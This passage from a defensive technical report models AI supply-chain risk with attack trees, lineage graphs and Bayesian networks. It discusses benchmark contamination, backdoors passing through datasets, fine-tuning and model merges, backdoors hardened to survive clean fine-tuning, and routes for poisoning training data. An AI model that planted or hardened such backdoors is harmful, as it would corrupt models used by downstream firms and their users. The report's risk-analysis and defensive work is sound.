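A leaf either succeeds or fails, but contamination can be partial. Li and colleagues found questions from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, in several training datasets. One dataset contained 79.48% of the benchmark and another 57.97%. A third, which drew on both, contained 37.95%, less than if it had included all of either one. Knowing that a dataset used contaminated sources therefore isn't enough to tell how contaminated it is. This leakage was accidental, but deliberate backdoors vary too. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports that components of speech models pass a backdoor on "at different intensities".

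The analyst can use a threshold, replacing "the data contains benchmark questions" with "the data contains at least 30% of the benchmark", or whatever level would do harm. For amounts that add up, the analyst can use a gate that requires any k of its n children, which Kordy and colleagues include among the connectors used in security diagrams. This gate suits the earlier case of an attacker who combines several routes into the training data. If an attack needs 250 documents and each of four sources can supply 100, the attacker needs any three sources. Listing the possibilities with AND and OR gates takes four combinations of three leaves. For any ten of 20 sources, it would take 184,756 combinations, so the k-of-n gate is more practical.

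Another answer is to put a probability on each link, but 0.5 could then describe either a link that always passes on half of a trait or one that passes on the whole trait half the time. Suppose contamination crosses two such links and does harm only if at least 40% of its original strength remains. If each link always halves the contamination, 25% remains and there is never any harm. If each link passes on all of it half the time, there is full-strength harm a quarter of the time. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25 in both cases, but it is the probability of harm only in the second.

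An analyst can represent both strength and chance by splitting a node into levels, such as "at least a weak backdoor" and "a strong backdoor". But each extra level needs its own probabilities, and the measured transmission rates are too scattered to provide them.

### Training that removes a backdoor

In a tree with only AND and OR nodes, an extra step never hurts the attacker. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call such trees coherent. This rule does not hold for AI supply chains, because further training sometimes removes a backdoor.

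Defence nodes, which appear in the formula as a NOT, deal with this. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, also let the attacker disable a defence. In their example, software updates would fix two vulnerabilities, but an attacker who hijacks the system that looks up internet addresses can stop the updates. A backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning fits the same pattern:

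```
backdoor survives = b AND NOT (t AND NOT h)
```

Here b means that the base model has a backdoor, t means that the firm does clean training that would normally remove the backdoor, and h means that the attacker has hardened the backdoor against such training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats a backdoor that survives clean fine-tuning as one of the main threats to AI agents.

Order also matters, because clean training may remove a backdoor only if it comes after the poisoning. The formula above does not distinguish between the two orders. *Semantics of Attack-Defense Trees for Dynamic Countermeasures* (2023) defines a tree by the sequences of events that count as successful attacks, and a countermeasure subtracts certain sequences from that set. An analyst could subtract "poison, then clean training" and keep "clean training, then poison".

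Negation also complicates the earlier method for finding the range of risk when some leaves are unknown. The highest risk now comes from setting unknown attack steps high and unknown defences low, and the lowest from doing the reverse. That still takes only two calculations, unless the same step helps one attack and hinders another. Fine-tuning can do this, since it may remove an ordinary backdoor and activate a dormant one. It lowers the risk if the chance of an ordinary backdoor is 0.3 and that of a dormant one is 0.1, but raises it if those chances are swapped. With ten steps of this kind, the analyst might have to try all 1,024 combinations of high and low settings.

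### One source, many victims

An analyst builds an attack tree backwards from one victim, so the tree cannot list everyone a corrupted source has harmed. This is the most serious of the six objections, because no extra gate solves it. Kordy and colleagues describe "attack jungles", an extension that allows several roots, and *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) defines tree components with several outputs. An analyst could use such a component to describe an upstream model once and connect it to many victims' trees, but would already have to know who the victims are.

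To find them, someone has to search the lineage graph forwards. The search marks the corrupted source, then everything derived directly from it, then everything derived from those, and stops when it finds nothing new. It needs to visit each artefact only once, however many routes lead there, so even a graph of millions of models is manageable.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, did something close to this for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for problems such as code that runs when the model is loaded. They traced fine-tuned models to their declared parents and searched public code and applications for the flagged models' names.

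| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 419 children of 136 flagged models, with 22,963 downloads between them |
| Public code on GitHub | 5,040 repositories that mention a flagged model |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 1,239 that mention one |

A firm's attack tree would show at most one of these cases. The search also reached models that had no warning of their own, because a scanner's warning is attached only to the model it flagged.

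The result is a list of the models and repositories that were exposed, some of which may not have been harmed. Only 43 of the 419 children were themselves flagged. Some of the others may be safe, since a child saved in a weights-only format does not inherit malicious code from its parent's file. Others had probably never been scanned. One popular sentiment classifier had 24 children, of which only four had moved to the safer format and most had no scan. Many code repositories used a flagged model only for automated tests. Whether a particular user is in danger depends on how that user loads and runs the model, and an attack tree is well suited to analysing this.

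### Branches nobody knows about

An analyst can draw only the branches that someone has thought of or recorded. Fault-tree analysts use a diamond for an event they have not developed further, and the same symbol works equally well for an unnamed teacher model. The diamond marks where the tree is incomplete, and the analyst can give that leaf a range from 0 to 1. The analyst still does not know which branches belong below it, and cannot use a diamond for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, because nobody would know where to put it.

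Lineage graphs have the same problem. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of Hugging Face models had no documented parent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot or hid. A documented parent may also be wrong. In September 2024, users compared the weights of a model called Reflection-70B with those of other models and found that it did not match its publisher's claims.

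Comparing weights can fill some of these gaps. *modelDNA* describes a method that identifies a model's relatives from a small sample of its weights and can estimate the proportions in a merge. The method prioritizes avoiding false accusations, so it presumably misses some real relationships. It also needs weights to compare. If a developer trained a student model from its own starting weights on text from a closed teacher model, the student's weights would probably not show which teacher was used.

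### One small lineage in three diagrams

Trees are not the only way to represent contamination that spreads. In this example, a dataset D has a 0.1 chance of containing poison. Two developers train models A and B on it. If D is poisoned, each model independently has a 0.5 chance of acquiring the backdoor. The firm merges A and B into its own model, F. We assume for now that F has the backdoor if either A or B does.

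```
F has the backdoor  (OR)
    It comes through A  (AND)
        d: D contains poison            0.1
        a: A learns the backdoor        0.5
    It comes through B  (AND)
        d: D contains poison            0.1
        b: B learns the backdoor        0.5
```

With d as a shared node, the probability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.075, whereas the simple rules would give 0.0975. The tree also shows that cleaning D would block both routes, and adding costs to the leaves would show which route is cheaper.

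An attack graph starts from facts and rules instead of a goal. In the version Bitton and colleagues use, some nodes are facts about the system, others are rules that need all their conditions (AND), and the rest are new facts that any one of several rules can establish (OR). Here the facts would include "D contains poison" and "A trained on D", and one rule would be that a model trained on poisoned data may acquire a backdoor. Software applies this rule to A, B and any other model with a recorded dataset, so nobody has to draw the routes by hand. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) notes that attack graphs, unlike attack trees, can have several goals and cycles.

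Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that generates attack graphs for computer networks, with rules for machine learning. Poisoning requires, among other things, write access to the training data and a model that the system keeps retraining. In their example, an attacker can either fool the model with specially chosen queries or break into a web server and from there poison the training data:

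```
Queries:     0.61 × 0.33                = 0.20
Poisoning:   0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66  = 0.10
```

The last number in each line is the impact, and the others are probabilities. Poisoning does twice the damage but needs three successful steps instead of one, so the method ranks the queries as the first threat to deal with.

That ranking is fragile because every probability is one of three fixed values. The paper's formula assigns 0.71 to an attack with low performance, but the example uses 0.35 for the poisoning step, which it classes as low-performance. The formula is probably a misprint, since an attack that performs badly should not have the highest chance of success. With 0.71, though, the poisoning route would tie with the other at 0.20.

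The calculation would never finish on a graph with a cycle, because it processes a node only after all the nodes that lead to it. It also treats routes into an OR node as independent, so on the small lineage it would give 0.0975, the same wrong answer as the simple tree rules.

A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which every node has a table of probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. This makes it better at representing partial effects. For example, a merge may dilute a backdoor that comes from only one model. The table for F could say:

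| A has the backdoor | B has the backdoor | Chance that F has it |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

The probability for F is now 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.0375. The main advantage is that the probabilities can be updated when somebody learns something new. If an investigator finds the backdoor in A, and A could only have acquired it from D, then D must be poisoned. The chance that B has the backdoor rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the chance that F has it from 0.0375 to 0.6, although nobody has examined either model. If the investigator instead finds that A is clean, the chance for B falls to about 0.026.

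Matthews and colleagues show how to convert any attack graph without cycles into a Bayesian network, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between the two at the start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks partly because they make assumptions about dependence visible, and because a node can hold a quantity instead of a yes or no.

The tables are hard to fill in because a node with n yes-or-no parents needs 2^n rows. Li and colleagues count 111 direct sources for the dataset FineWeb, so its table would need more than 10^33 rows. Analysts usually avoid this by assuming that each parent acts independently, which reduces the table to 111 numbers. But that assumption rules out attacks in which two components that are harmless on their own do damage together.

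| Diagram | What it needs | What it answers here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree with shared nodes | A goal, the steps towards it and values for the leaves | How an attacker could corrupt F, at what cost, and what would stop it | Other victims of D |
| Attack graph | Facts about the system and general rules | Everything that poison in D could lead to | The effect of shared ancestors, if the calculation assumes independence |
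| Bayesian network | A probability table for every node | What a discovery about A implies for B and F | The attacker's costs and choices |
| Lineage graph | Records of what derives from what | Which ancestors A and B share, and what else derives from D | Whether the contamination passed on |

### Using a tree and a lineage graph together

A firm probably needs both the tree and the lineage graph, because each supplies something the other lacks. The procedure below is this report's own synthesis of the ideas above, and nobody has tested it.

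1. Draw the attack tree from the firm's own point of view, and stop at leaves that name a specific artefact, such as "the monitor's base model has a backdoor".
2. Identify each artefact by the hash of its files, not its name, and find it in the lineage graph.
3. Search backwards from each artefact. Where two searches meet, add the common ancestor to the tree as a shared node. Where a search ends at a missing record, add an undeveloped leaf with a range of probabilities.
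4. Calculate the tree with a method that handles shared nodes.
5. When someone discovers that an ancestor is corrupt, search forwards from it and notify everyone who uses its descendants. Each of them can then use their own tree to judge whether the corruption could hurt them.

Step 3 would have caught the mistake in the earlier example of the assistant and its monitor, where two leaves with different names were the same base model. Searching two short lineages would have revealed this to the firm, which could not have discovered it by studying its tree.

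Step 5 divides the work sensibly. Whoever maintains the lineage graph, such as a model hub, can find the exposed users but does not know what each one does with the model. Those users know what their own assistants can do, such as change prescriptions at a hospital or issue refunds at a shop, but cannot see who else downloaded the same files.

The procedure depends on accurate records, because a false parent in the lineage graph would create a false shared node or hide a real one. The firm should therefore record which links rest on a signed statement, which on a comparison of weights and which only on the publisher's unverified claim. A public lineage graph would also help attackers, because it shows which ancestors have the most descendants. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* found 26 original models with more than 1,000 descendants over one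 or more generations. But attackers can already find popular models from download counts, while defenders have no comparable way to find everything derived from them.
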